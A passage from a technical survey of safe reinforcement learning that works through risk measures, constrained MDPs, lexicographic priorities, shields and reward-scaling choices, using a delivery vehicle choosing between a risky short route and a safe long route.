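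Rezaee and colleagues' algorithm is less strict. It learns a fixed number of quantiles of the total reward for each action and uses the lowest as the action's value. The lowest quantile is in effect the VaR at a small α, so an accident with probability below α can leave the value unchanged.

They tested it in a traffic simulator on two tasks. In one, an obstacle hid pedestrians who were approaching a crossing. In the other, a barrier on a curve could hide a stationary car. The table compares three learned planners from the same family with two hand-written ones.

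| Planner | Collision rate, curve | Mean speed, curve | Mean reward, curve | Collision rate, crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, maximises the mean | 37.6% | 9.9 m/s | 133 | 17.2% |
| Learned, maximises the mean using quantiles | 26.1% | 8.4 m/s | 111 | 17.8% |
| Learned, maximises the lowest quantile | 3.7% | 4.2 m/s | 122 | 6.4% |
| Hand-written, ignores all obstacles | 50.5% | 14.5 m/s | 148 | 45.3% |
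| Hand-written, assumes a hidden obstacle | 0% | 7.3 m/s | 135 | 4.0% |

Maximising the lowest quantile greatly reduced collisions, but the experiment does not show that using the mean was the problem. On the curve, the planner that ignored all obstacles had the highest mean reward of the five. A vehicle that collided lost only the rewards it would have earned afterwards, so the reward function favoured reckless driving over safe driving. With a larger penalty for collisions, maximising the mean might have worked too.

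Some of the improvement may also have come from easier learning. At the crossing, the planner that maximised the lowest quantile earned a mean reward of 103. The first planner in the table was supposed to maximise the mean but evidently failed, since it earned only 76. The hand-written planner that assumed a hidden obstacle had fewer collisions than any learned planner in the table, and on the curve it was faster than the cautious learned planner. Rezaee and colleagues also tried versions that valued each action as if the vehicle would repeat it for ever. One of these stood still at the crossing, and another had a collision rate of 49 per cent on the curve.

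### Subtracting a measure of spread

Majumdar and Pavone show that subtracting the variance from the mean reward can select a controller that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse, although the method looks like a reasonable compromise between the mean and the worst case. In four equally likely situations, one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. Because these are costs, the variance is added to the mean, which gives 3.75 for the first controller and 3.44 for the second. A robot that minimises this score picks the second controller because its costs are closer together.

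In an MDP, penalising variance can make a controller turn down rewards. *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (Baier, Piribauer and Starke, 2024) builds on an earlier proof that a policy which maximises the mean minus the variance must minimise its future rewards once it has earned enough. An extra reward on a good run raises the mean but moves that run further from it, and the variance grows with the square of that distance.

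Suppose, for example, that the long route is closed and the delivery vehicle can collect an extra reward of 1 on any trip without a scrape. Collecting it raises the mean by 0.99 and the variance by 9.91. With λ = 0.2, the score falls by 0.99, so the vehicle does not collect the reward.

Baier and colleagues looked for a measure that avoids this behaviour. They considered the semi-variance, which counts only runs below the mean. It can still produce the behaviour, because an extra reward on a good run raises the mean and leaves the bad runs further below it. For every λ above 0, they construct an MDP in which the best policy has to minimise its later rewards.

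The mean absolute deviation works if λ is at most 1/2. One of their examples shows why larger values fail. A run ends immediately with a reward of 0 with probability 1 − p. Otherwise the controller earns at least 1 and can choose whether to collect more. The mean absolute deviation is then 2(1 − p) times the mean, so the score is

E[G] × [ 1 − 2λ(1 − p) ]

If λ is above 1/2 and p is small enough, the bracket is negative and the best policy earns as little as possible. Baier and colleagues prove that, for any λ up to 1/2, some optimal policy maximises its expected future reward once its total reward has reached the highest attainable mean. That policy may have to choose some actions at random.

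They also study a simpler rule, which penalises only the shortfall below a threshold t that the designer fixes in advance:

E[G] − λ × E[ max(t − G, 0) ]

A good run can't affect the threshold, so the controller never improves its score by forgoing rewards above it. With t = 10 and λ = 1.5, the short route scores 3.59 and the long route scores 10.

These criteria take more computation than the mean. Deciding whether any policy can exceed a given value of the mean minus the variance takes exponential time in the worst case. For the mean absolute deviation, a fast general method is very unlikely to exist, even for evaluating a system with no choices to make. The threshold rule is easier because the program only has to add the running total, up to t, to the state. In a test on a model with 18 million states, a threshold of 13 raised the number of states to 240 million, and the calculation took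 about 40 minutes. For the mean absolute deviation, the largest model tested had about 200,000 states and took less than 200 seconds.

The proofs assume that rewards are never negative, so they do not directly cover a controller with penalties. Baier and colleagues also leave open whether the resulting policies behave sensibly in practice, a question for future case studies.

### Planning for tail risk over several steps

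A controller that maximises CVaR never has a reason to refuse a reward, but CVaR is difficult to apply to a sequence of decisions. Suppose that, before choosing a route, the vehicle has a 4 per cent chance of finding its load damaged at the depot, which carries a penalty of 1,000. The designer wants to maximise the mean reward over the worst 5 per cent of trips. Every trip with a damaged load is in this group whichever route the vehicle takes, so only the mean of those trips matters, and the short route's mean is higher by 1. The other 1 per cent of trips in this group have an undamaged load, and for them the risk of a scrape makes the long route better. The best plan is therefore to take the short route if the load is damaged and the long route if it isn't.

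Suppose the load is damaged and the controller applies the same criterion to the rest of the trip. It compares −84 with 10 and takes the long route, contrary to the plan. This is called time inconsistency, which means that a plan that was optimal at the start no longer looks optimal later, although nothing unforeseen has happened. The example also violates the independence axiom, so by Bowling and colleagues' theorem no expected sum of rewards can represent a preference for the higher CVaR.

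One remedy is to follow the original plan and record the running total in the state. A standard formula for CVaR makes this possible:

CVaR_α = max over b of { b − (1/α) × E[ max(b − G, 0) ] }

For the short route the best b is 16, giving 16 − 20 × 0.01 × 500 = −84. A program can fix b, work backwards to find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below b, and then search for the best b. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses this approach and shows that the best policy needs no random choices once the state includes the running total.

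The running total can take many values, so researchers have tried to store the current risk level instead, a number between 0 and 1. Chow and colleagues published such a method in 2015, and others built on it until Hau and colleagues found MDPs in 2023 where it returns the wrong policy. Godbout and Durand explain that the method's step-by-step calculation can overestimate a policy's CVaR, so maximizing the estimate may select a policy that only appears to be the best. They also construct an MDP in which no single policy based on the stored risk level is optimal for every starting risk level α. They advise designers to train a separate policy for each starting risk level they intend to use.

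Other shortcuts also have problems. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that several algorithms that learn the whole distribution of rewards produce policies that are optimal neither for the CVaR of the whole run nor for a criterion applied afresh at every step. Algorithms that adjust the policy directly use only the worst runs. At α = 5 per cent, they learn nothing from 95 of every 100 simulated runs, which *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) identifies as a cause of slow learning. It also notes that policies based only on the present state have performed well in practice, even though the best policy generally depends on history. For weighted averages of CVaRs, *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) finds only a few earlier methods that optimise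 the score of the whole run.

Majumdar and Pavone recommend avoiding time inconsistency by applying the criterion at every step to the reward of that step plus the risk score of what follows. The controller's original plan then remains the best one at every later step. They concede that the final score is hard to interpret. The method can also be very cautious, because over two steps it can focus on the worst 5 per cent of the worst 5 per cent, which is only 0.25 per cent of runs.

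### Whether the mean is enough

A defender of the mean can say that a properly scaled reward already includes any reasonable aversion to risk. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, gives the example of someone who prefers a certain £100 to a 50 per cent chance of £300. This person can still be maximising expected utility if the first £100 is worth more to them than the next £200. Similarly, a designer who thinks the short route too risky can raise C above 600 and still use the mean. For the original vehicle, using CVaR at 5 per cent has the same effect as multiplying C by 20. This equivalence fails in the damaged-load example, because the weight of a scrape there depends on what else has gone wrong.

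Thoma doubts that decreasing value explains all reasonable caution. Suppose a rescue service can save one person for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of saving three. If every life counts equally, the gamble has the higher mean, 1.5 lives saved compared with 1. She expects many people would choose to save the one person, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

Thoma's view changes when a designer or regulator decides for many machines at once. She imagines a self-driving car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3 per cent chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two. A single driver might reasonably stay in lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 independent cases, however, the expected number of deaths is 300 from staying in lane and 200 from changing lanes, and the chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 people is only about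 0.7 per cent. Thoma concludes that caution in each individual case is unreasonable from this perspective, since it almost certainly leads to more deaths.

The delivery vehicle gives a similar result. Over 100 trips, always taking the short route has a 26 per cent chance of earning less than always taking the long one. Over 20,000 trips, the chance is less than 0.3 per cent. The CVaR of the fleet's total over the same trips is about 205,000 by the short route and exactly 200,000 by the long route, so the short route is now better even by CVaR. The designer must therefore decide whether the criterion applies to each trip or to the fleet's total.

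This defence assumes that the accidents are independent. If one faulty sensor update can make every vehicle scrape its machine on the same day, adding more vehicles does not average out the risk. The fleet must also survive its losses long enough for its results to approach the average.

Using the mean also requires an accurate estimate of the probability. At C = 500, raising the chance of a scrape from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent makes the means of the two routes equal. To tell these probabilities apart with reasonable confidence, the designer would need to observe about 10,000 trips by the short route. A rarer and more serious accident would require far more trips.

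CVaR gives some protection against such errors. Majumdar and Pavone point out that it equals the worst mean over a set of probability distributions. At α = 5 per cent, these distributions can make any run up to 20 times as likely as the model assumes. For the short route, the worst distribution raises the chance of a scrape to 20 per cent, and the mean, 0.2 × (−484) + 0.8 × 16, is again −84.

If the designer knows roughly how wrong the estimate could be, they can use a narrower set of probabilities. García and Fernández describe a criterion that maximises the lowest mean over all the transition probabilities the designer considers possible. If the chance of a scrape lies between 0.5 and 2 per cent, the short route's lowest mean is 6, so the vehicle takes the long route. This criterion is much less pessimistic than the worst case over runs, because likely outcomes still count. If the model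 omits a type of accident, CVaR cannot account for it, because multiplying a probability of 0 by 20 still gives 0.

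## Combining safety with performance

A penalty for each scrape puts safety and performance on the same scale. The designer can instead measure them separately, giving each policy a delivery total and a probability of a scrape. The delivery total counts the step penalties and the delivery reward but not the scrape penalty. The short route has a delivery total of 16 and a scrape probability of 0.01, while the long route has a delivery total of 10 and a scrape probability of 0.

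Suppose the average scrape probability per trip may not exceed 0.005. If the vehicle picks the short route at random for a share p of its trips, then

expected delivery total = 16p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 6p

scrape probability = 0.01p

The limit allows any p up to 0.5, and the delivery total grows with p. The best policy therefore takes each route half the time, with an expected delivery total of 13. Only some of the usual methods for combining objectives can find this mixture.

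| Method | What the designer supplies | Vehicle's choice | Expected delivery total | Scrape probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, C = 500 | A weight for each objective | Short | 16 | 0.01 |
| Weighted sum, C = 1,000 | A weight for each objective | Long | 10 | 0 |
| Product of delivery total and a safety score of 1 or 0 | The function | Short | 16 | 0.01 |
| Strict priority for safety | An order of importance | Long | 10 | 0 |
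| Limit of 0.005, random choices allowed | A limit | Half and half | 13 | 0.005 |
| Limit of 0.005 in every state, no random choices | A limit | Long | 10 | 0 |
| Probabilistic shield at 0.005 | A limit and a model of the hazard | Half and half | 13 | 0.005 |

### Weighted sums

Designers typically multiply each objective by a weight and add the results. The sum is an ordinary step reward, so any program that solves MDPs can maximise it. If every weight is above 0, no other policy can do better than the optimal policy on any objective without doing worse on another.

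For the vehicle, C is the weight on a scrape, and the score is

10 + 6p − C × 0.01p = 10 + (6 − 0.01C) × p

This is a straight line in p. It rises when C is below 600, so the vehicle always takes the short route, and falls when C is above 600, so the vehicle always takes the long one. At exactly 600 every mixture scores 10, so every policy is optimal, including both the half-and-half policy and the one that breaks the limit on every trip.

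Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a monitoring task. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third region between them. The best policy is to choose between the robot's two available moves with equal probability, but no fixed weights reliably produce this policy. If all three regions have equal weights, every policy earns the same reward, and with other weights the robot can do best by neglecting one of the regions.

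A weighted sum can also miss a policy that makes no random choices. Suppose a third route takes 8 steps and has a scrape probability of 0.005. Its delivery total is 12, so it is the best single route within the limit. But the short route outscores it whenever C is below 800, and the long route outscores it whenever C is above 400, so no value of C selects this middle route. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, explain the general rule. If we plot the best attainable performance against the level of safety, a weighted sum can reach only the points on the curve's outer envelope, so it skips any stretch where the curve sags inwards.

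### Products and other nonlinear functions

A product can reward balance between objectives, since a score of 0 on one objective makes the product 0. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, AAMAS, 2025) gives the example of a taxi that serves two neighbourhoods, A and B. In the time available, it can make three trips in A, one trip in each, or two trips in B. A weighted sum with weights a and b gives these plans scores of 3a, a + b and 2b. The balanced plan scores highest only if b is more than twice a and also less than a, which is impossible with positive weights. The square root of the product gives scores of 0, 1 and 0, so it selects the balanced plan.

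Multiplying performance by a safety factor can penalize unsafe behavior too little. Suppose the designer multiplies the delivery total by 0 if there is a scrape and by 1 otherwise. The short route then has an expected score of 0.99 × 16 = 15.84, against 10 for the long route. A scrape only cancels that trip's delivery total of 16, so this rule is the same as a weighted sum with C = 16.

If the function W is nonlinear, the designer must also decide whether to apply it before or after taking the mean. The designer can apply W to the expected total for each objective, which gives W(E[totals]), or apply W to the totals from each run and then take the mean, which gives E[W(totals)]. The two are equal for a weighted sum but generally differ for other functions.

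Suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi makes three trips in A or two in B. The expected totals are 1.5 and 1, and the square root of their product is 1.22, which is higher than the balanced plan's 1. But every run leaves one neighbourhood with no trips and scores 0, so the function's expected value is 0.

The vehicle shows how this affects a safety limit. Let W be the delivery total minus 1,000 times any excess of scrapes over 0.005.

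| Policy | W of the expected totals | Expectation of W |
|---|---|---|
| Always short | 11 | 6.05 |
| Always long | 10 | 10 |
| Half and half | 13 | 8.025 |

W of the expected totals favours the mixture, because its expected number of scrapes is exactly 0.005. A single trip has either 0 or 1 scrapes, so under the expectation of W each scrape lowers W by 995, however rare scrapes are. A coin toss between two routes then scores the average of the two routes' scores, which can never exceed the higher one. Peng and colleagues say that W of the expected totals makes sense for a decision that repeats many times, but it does not optimise the result of any particular run. A fleet operator with an annual accident target might use it, but a designer who cares about each trip needs the expectation of W.

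Peng and colleagues maximise the expectation of W. As with the mean step reward of a trip, the usual backward calculation fails because the best action depends on earlier rewards. If W is the product of two totals, a controller starting from nothing should take 1 on each objective rather than 10 on the first alone, but one that already has 10 on the second should take the 10. The state must therefore include the rewards earned so far, R, and the number of steps left, n:

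V(s, R, n) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, R + r(s, a), n − 1), with V(s, R, 0) = W(R)

To keep the number of cases manageable, the program rounds each accumulated reward down to a multiple of a chosen increment. Peng and colleagues prove that with fine enough rounding the policy comes as close to the optimum as the designer likes, provided that W is smooth, meaning that a small change in the rewards never makes W jump. This condition excludes rules that drop suddenly at a threshold. The running time grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Over 100 time steps with rounding to whole numbers, the program may have to consider 10,000 combinations of rewards per state for two objectives and 10 billion for five.

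They tested the method on a taxi with several queues of passengers and on a robot that collects resources among enemies.

| Task and function | Peng and colleagues' method | Weighted sum, equal weights | Best of three other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 2 queues, geometric mean | 7.56 | 0 | 6.41 |
| Taxi, 5 queues, geometric mean | 2.31 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Taxi, 2 queues, worst-served queue | 3.00 | 0 | 4.07 |
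| Robot, resources minus the cube of damage above 2 | 3.40 | 1.20 | 1.44 |

The method outperformed the alternatives in most settings, but the third row shows one of a few exceptions. The experiments used coarser rounding than the proof allows, so the guarantee did not cover these runs. Both environments were deterministic, so the tests provide little evidence about rare accidents.

### Strict priority

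Under strict priority, also called lexicographic order, the designer needs only to rank the objectives. *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic, 2021) ranks three. Its method first keeps only the policies with the highest probability of staying safe. Of these, it keeps the policies most likely to complete the task, and from those it chooses one that maximises the discounted sum of performance rewards.

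The vehicle always takes the long route under this rule, even if a delivery by the short route would earn a million, because any use of the short route raises the probability of a scrape. A weighted sum with a large enough C makes the same choice here, but no fixed C matches strict priority for every possible gain and risk. Strict priority violates what Bowling and colleagues call the continuity axiom. A clean short trip is better than a long trip, which is better than a scrape, yet no gamble between the clean short trip and the scrape is exactly as good as the long trip.

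Bozkurt and colleagues warn against merging safety and the task into one requirement, since doing so in their case study could greatly reduce the probability of staying safe. Under a merged requirement, a run that fails the task safely gets the same score as one that ends in a crash. A controller that is unlikely to complete the task safely therefore loses little by taking risks.

A weakness of strict priority is that the top objective can determine every choice, because the lower objectives only break ties and exact ties are rare when the probabilities come from data. If the long route had a one-in-a-billion chance of a scrape and the vehicle could wait at the depot, it would wait there for ever to avoid that risk.

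An optimal policy may not exist. In an example from Bozkurt and colleagues, a controller earns 1 for every step it stays in one state, but its task requires it to keep returning to another state that earns nothing. It can always earn more by returning less often, and it still completes the task as long as it never stops returning. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore look for a policy within a chosen margin of the best attainable performance, and such a policy may need random choices. Their learning algorithm needs no model of the environment, but its guarantee covers only the policy it converges to, not its behaviour while it learns.

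### Limits on an expected cost

In a constrained MDP, the designer chooses one quantity to maximise and sets a limit on the expected total of another. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected return, J_C the expected total cost and d the limit. For a small model, a linear program finds the best policy, including the probabilities of any random choices. Larger problems usually require a Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

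max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of [ J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d) ]

The program alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ. It raises λ when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is below the limit, so the designer does not have to tune the weight by hand.

For the vehicle, λ serves as C and settles around 600, the value at which the weighted sum does not distinguish between mixtures. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that a program that stops adjusting λ may end up with a policy far from optimal. They solve this by making λ part of the state and continuing to update it while the controller operates.

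Suppose the vehicle updates λ after every trip by adding η(s − 0.005), where η is a small constant and s is the number of scrapes on that trip. While λ is below 600, the vehicle takes the short route, and each trip without a scrape lowers λ by 0.005η. A scrape raises λ by 0.995η, which usually takes it above 600. The vehicle then takes the long route until λ falls back below 600. Over time it makes equal numbers of short and long trips, and the scrape rate approaches 0.005.

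Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. The long-run averages meet every limit with probability 1, and the performance comes within a margin of the optimum that shrinks with η. They assume that some policy stays strictly within all the limits. However, the result applies to long-run averages, whereas the vehicle runs a risk of 0.01 on each of its short trips, which may come in long unbroken series.

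A limit on an expected total also ignores how scrapes are distributed across trips. An average of 0.005 scrapes per trip could mean one scrape in 200 trips or 100 scrapes in a single trip out of 20,000. The usual formula discounts the costs too, so later scrapes count for less. With γ = 0.9, a scrape on the second step counts as 0.9 of a scrape, so the vehicle could take the short route 56 per cent of the time and still appear to meet the limit. A scrape on the thirtieth step would count as less than 0.05. A designer who discounts the rewards should therefore leave the safety cost undiscounted.

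### Limits on the probability of failure

The designer can avoid both gaps by limiting the probability that a run ever reaches a failure state. In *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020), Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues maximise the expected discounted reward among policies whose failure probability is at most Δ. If no policy meets the limit, they choose the one with the lowest risk and use the reward only to break ties.

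A controller that makes random choices has to keep track of how much risk it has left. Suppose the vehicle starts at the depot with a risk budget of 0.005 and tosses a coin to choose its route. The remaining budget becomes 0.01 if it takes the short route and 0 if it takes the long one, so the average is still 0.005. Brázdil and colleagues update the limit in this way after every action, using a learned estimate of the future risk. Their method solves a linear program over a sample of possible futures instead of the whole model. This let them handle models with about 6.5 million states, whereas the largest model used with an earlier method that has formal guarantees had 752. Their method lacks those guarantees, and they recommend the earlier one where guarantees matter more than size.

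Random choices increase performance, but they can be hard to defend after an accident, when an operator would have to explain that the vehicle took the more dangerous route at random. For this reason, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, want policies without random choices. They also require the limit to hold in every state, not only on average from the start. In each state, the controller should take the best-performing action whose failure probability is within the limit, or the least dangerous action if none is. At the depot, the delivery vehicle would take the long route and earn 10, compared with 13 for the mixture.

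This requirement can make a learning program switch between policies for ever. In Lee and colleagues' example, a controller stands between a failure state on its left and a second state on its right that leads towards the goal. It moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction otherwise. Every step has a penalty of 1, so "left" gives a higher total reward because it ends the run sooner, even if in failure. The limit on the probability of failure is 0.85, which is unrealistically high but makes the problem easy to see.

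Suppose the current policy is to go right. The program calculates that going left once and then right every other time would fail with probability 0.82. This is within the limit, so the program switches to "left". But the new policy goes left every time, and its failure probability is 0.89. The program switches back to "right", calculates 0.82 again, and repeats the mistake.

To prevent this, Lee and colleagues calculate the probability of failure within one step, then two, and so on, and rule out any action that exceeds the limit at any of these horizons. The program never restores an excluded action, so the switching stops. In a grid with a cliff, the ordinary method classified unsafe policies as safe over a wide range of limits around 0.8, while the new one settled on policies within the limit. However, the new method may also exclude acceptable actions.

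*Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* (2023) continues the same researchers' work. It derives a stable update rule and proves that the rule meets some of their requirements, but the rule produces even more cautious policies than the earlier method. A looser version, which adjusts how readily the program's assessment of an action changes, is less cautious than both. It is stable on the left-or-right example, but it is a heuristic without a general proof. A designer who wants a predictable controller, a limit in every state and the best possible performance still has no complete method.

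### Shields

A shield enforces the limit by removing actions before the controller can take them. The step rewards then only need to describe performance, and for the vehicle the designer can drop C.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, begin by calculating the lowest attainable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. This probability, β(s), is 1 in an unsafe state and elsewhere satisfies

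β(s) = min over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) × β(s′)

The program slightly overestimates β so that any error is on the safe side. It then adds to the state a safety level q, the highest probability of failure still allowed. With each action, the controller also chooses a safety level for every possible next state. The shield permits the choice only if the average of the new levels is at most q and no new level is below the β of its state. An ordinary learning algorithm then maximises the reward among the permitted actions.

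At the depot, the vehicle has q = 0.005. The first point on the short route has β = 0.01, so it requires a safety level of at least 0.01. The shield therefore prevents the vehicle from choosing the short route with certainty. It does allow a random choice between the short and long routes, and choosing each with probability 0.5 gives an average level of exactly 0.005. A simpler shield that blocked every route with a risk above 0.005 would leave only the long route.

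Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy under the shield that depends only on the current state and safety level keeps the failure probability within the limit, even while the controller is still learning. If β is exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies that meet the limit. These results assume a finite model, a limit that some policy can meet, and known transition probabilities for everything that affects safety. The rest of the environment can be unknown. In their Pac-Man test, for example, the shield's model included the player and the ghost but not the coins, and it still had more than 100,000 states.

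In six simulated environments with limits between 0.001 and 0.05, the shielded controller stayed within the limit throughout training. In every environment it earned more reward than two common constrained learning algorithms, which learned to respect the limit but had trouble earning rewards as well. The shielded controller learned more slowly than an unconstrained one, and much more slowly when the quickest path crossed lava and it had to find a way around. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues accept that known safety dynamics are a strong assumption, and Bozkurt and colleagues note that shields cannot be used directly in a completely unknown environment.

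### Whether safety belongs in the reward

In *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024) argue for keeping safety in the reward. They object that constrained methods often produce poor policies because the designer has tuned the safety threshold badly. Their algorithm estimates the discounted probability Q of a future violation and reduces each positive reward r to (1 − λQ) × r. It also gives a fixed penalty for entering an unsafe state. The controller can then find what they call a natural trade-off between safety and performance. In seven simulated robot tasks, the algorithm had considerably fewer violations than six other methods, with similar or higher rewards.

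This does not remove the need for tuning, because the designer still has to set how aggressively the controller pursues reward. But a stronger argument for a single trade-off is that every limit implies a price. At a limit of 0.005, the vehicle gives up 3 per trip to prevent 0.005 scrapes, or 600 per scrape. If a scrape costs 50 to repair, the limit wastes money. If it costs 10,000, the limit is too loose, and the controller will still use all the allowed risk because the constrained problem has no reward for staying further below the limit. With a weighted sum, the designer has to state the price and apply it everywhere.

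Ramirez and colleagues argue instead for constraints when requirements are not negotiable. They write about deep learning in general, but their argument applies equally to a controller. Anyone can check whether a controller meets a limit of 0.005 on the scrape probability, but an inspector cannot tell from a weight of 600 how often the vehicle will scrape the machine. Lowering the weight C from 700 to 500 raises the scrape probability from 0 to 0.01, yet the change can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising the limit from 0.005 to 0.01 openly relaxes the requirement. Finding a suitable weight can also take several training runs. In one of their examples, half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and the search for the right penalty took seven full training runs, while a constrained method needed one.

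Penalties may suit soft preferences better than hard constraints do. Also, a model that meets a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data.

A combined reward can also provide guarantees. Honari and colleagues prove that, if λ satisfies a certain condition, their controller assigns a higher value to every safe action than to any unsafe one. The proof assumes that safety violations do not depend on chance and that an unsafe action leads to a violation within a known number of steps. The short route does not meet these assumptions, since it leads to a scrape only once in 100 trips. When accidents are random, a reward can discourage risk but does not by itself guarantee any particular accident rate.

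A limit does provide such a guarantee, but sometimes no policy can meet it. If the long route closes and the vehicle must make its delivery, every trip has a scrape probability of 0.01, so no policy meets a limit of 0.005. A Lagrangian method would keep raising λ. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which imposes limits state by state, explains that λ goes to infinity in states where the constraint is infeasible, and the program ignores performance there. It also notes that nobody knows in advance which states these are. The designer can prepare for this case by having the controller take the least dangerous action available, as Brázdil and colleagues and Lee and colleagues do. A weighted sum needs no such rule because it always ranks the available actions, but it also doesn't indicate when the controller can no longer meet its safety requirement.

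A limit also doesn't prevent the controller from trading safety for performance. While its risk is below 0.005, the constrained vehicle accepts any increase in scrapes that makes deliveries faster. Only strict priority for safety or a limit of 0 rules out every such trade, and either may keep the vehicle at the depot if no route is perfectly safe. A designer can instead combine a limit with a penalty. The vehicle would then take the short route for half its trips if C is below 600, and always take the long route if C is above 600. The penalty rewards extra safety below the limit, and the limit caps the risk however large the reward for performance is.

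The combination also helps when the model is wrong. Suppose the designer builds a shield on an estimated scrape probability of 0.004 when the true value is 0.01. The shield permits the short route on every trip, and the vehicle scrapes the machine twice as often as the limit allows. A sensor that reports the wrong position could make the shield fail in the same way. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that a future version could learn the safety dynamics and use cautious estimates until it has better ones.

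Putting safety in the reward can fail in the same way. With C = 1,000 and the same wrong estimate, the short route scores 12 and the long route 10, so the vehicle still takes the short route. But if the designer has moved safety entirely into the shield, the shield is the only protection against a scrape. If the reward behind the shield still included a penalty of 2,000, the short route would score 8 and the vehicle would take the long route despite the error.

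## Setting the reward numbers

If the delivery vehicle maximises its expected total reward, it takes the long route only when the penalty for a scrape exceeds 6/p, where p is the probability of a scrape on the short route. This condition illustrates the designer's two difficulties in setting reward numbers. A number's size has meaning only in comparison with the others, and the size needed depends on how often accidents happen.

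### Rewards as exchange rates

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy has the highest expected total. If every reward is multiplied by 10, giving penalties of 10 per step and 10,000 per scrape and a reward of 200 per delivery, the short route scores 60 instead of 6 and the long route scores 100 instead of 10, so the vehicle still takes the long route.

Only the ratios between the numbers matter, and each ratio is an exchange rate between two outcomes. At C = 1,000, the designer would accept 1,000 extra steps, or give up the reward for 50 deliveries, to prevent one scrape. If a step costs the operator 10 pence, the designer is valuing a scrape at £100. Knox and colleagues use similar calculations to audit published driving rewards.

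Some reward ratios don't affect a particular choice. Both routes end in a delivery, so the delivery reward of 20 cancels out when the vehicle compares their totals. The size of that reward would matter if the vehicle could also wait at the depot for a reward of 0. With a delivery reward of 8, the routes would score −6 and −2, so the vehicle would never leave.

Rescaling also leaves the choice unchanged under the discounted sum, the long-run average, the minimum rule and CVaR, because these scores all grow in proportion to the rewards. It can change the choice if the score subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, because the variance grows with the square of the rewards. At C = 500, the mean minus 0.001 times the variance is 8.5 for the short route and 10 for the long one. Dividing every reward by 10 changes these scores to 1.08 and 1, so the vehicle switches to the short route.

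### Adding a constant to every step

Some algorithms and proofs require rewards that are never negative. A designer may add 1 to the reward for every step to meet this requirement, but doing so can unintentionally change the vehicle's route. At C = 500, the short route has an expected total reward of 11 and the long route 10. After the addition, the totals are 15 and 20, because the short route has four steps and the long route has ten, so the vehicle now takes the long route.

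Adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change which policy is best when all runs have the same length, because every run's total changes by the same amount. The same is true when the objective is the long-run average, which rises by the constant under every policy, or a discounted sum over runs that never end, which rises by the constant divided by 1 − γ. When runs can end early, a positive constant favors longer runs and a negative one favors finishing quickly, even by failing.

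Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a different kind of addition does not change which policies are optimal. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For example, a designer who wants to reward the vehicle for getting closer to its destination could give a bonus of 1 for every step forward, but this would add 4 to the short route and 10 to the long one. If Φ(s) is instead minus the number of steps left by the quickest route, the depot has the value −4 and the first point on the long route has the value −9. With γ = 1, entering the long route adds −5 and the nine later steps add 9, so both routes gain a total of 4.

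### How the penalty depends on the scrape probability

The expected total of the short route is 16 − pC, and that of the long route is 10. The vehicle therefore takes the long route if

C > 6/p

where 6 is the cost of the six extra steps. The penalty must exceed 600 at p = 0.01 and 6,000 at p = 0.001. No single penalty keeps the vehicle off the short route for every value of p above 0.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the penalty is for. If a scrape does as much harm as 1,000 steps, C should be 1,000 whatever p is. At p = 0.001 the short route then scores 15, and the vehicle should take it. But if the designer wants the safest route regardless of speed, C has to rise as scrapes become rarer, so it no longer measures the harm. Limits and shields serve this second aim directly. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prefer a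 filter that overrides unsafe actions, because limits on an expected cost can still allow rare catastrophic failures.

A controller that plans with a model uses the designer's estimate of p, so the penalty must exceed 6 divided by that estimate. A penalty of 1,000 is enough at the true probability of 0.01, but it failed when the designer's estimate was 0.004 because the penalty then had to exceed 1,500.

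Errors of this size are common with little data. Suppose the designer estimates p from 500 trips by the short route. These trips will produce 5 scrapes on average, but there is a 12 per cent chance of 2 or fewer. The estimate is then at most 0.004, and a penalty of 1,000 is too small. Doubling C to 2,000 reduces the chance of a wrong choice to 4 per cent. There is a 0.7 per cent chance that the 500 trips produce no scrapes, in which case the estimate is 0 and no penalty is large enough.

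### Sufficient penalties when outcomes are certain

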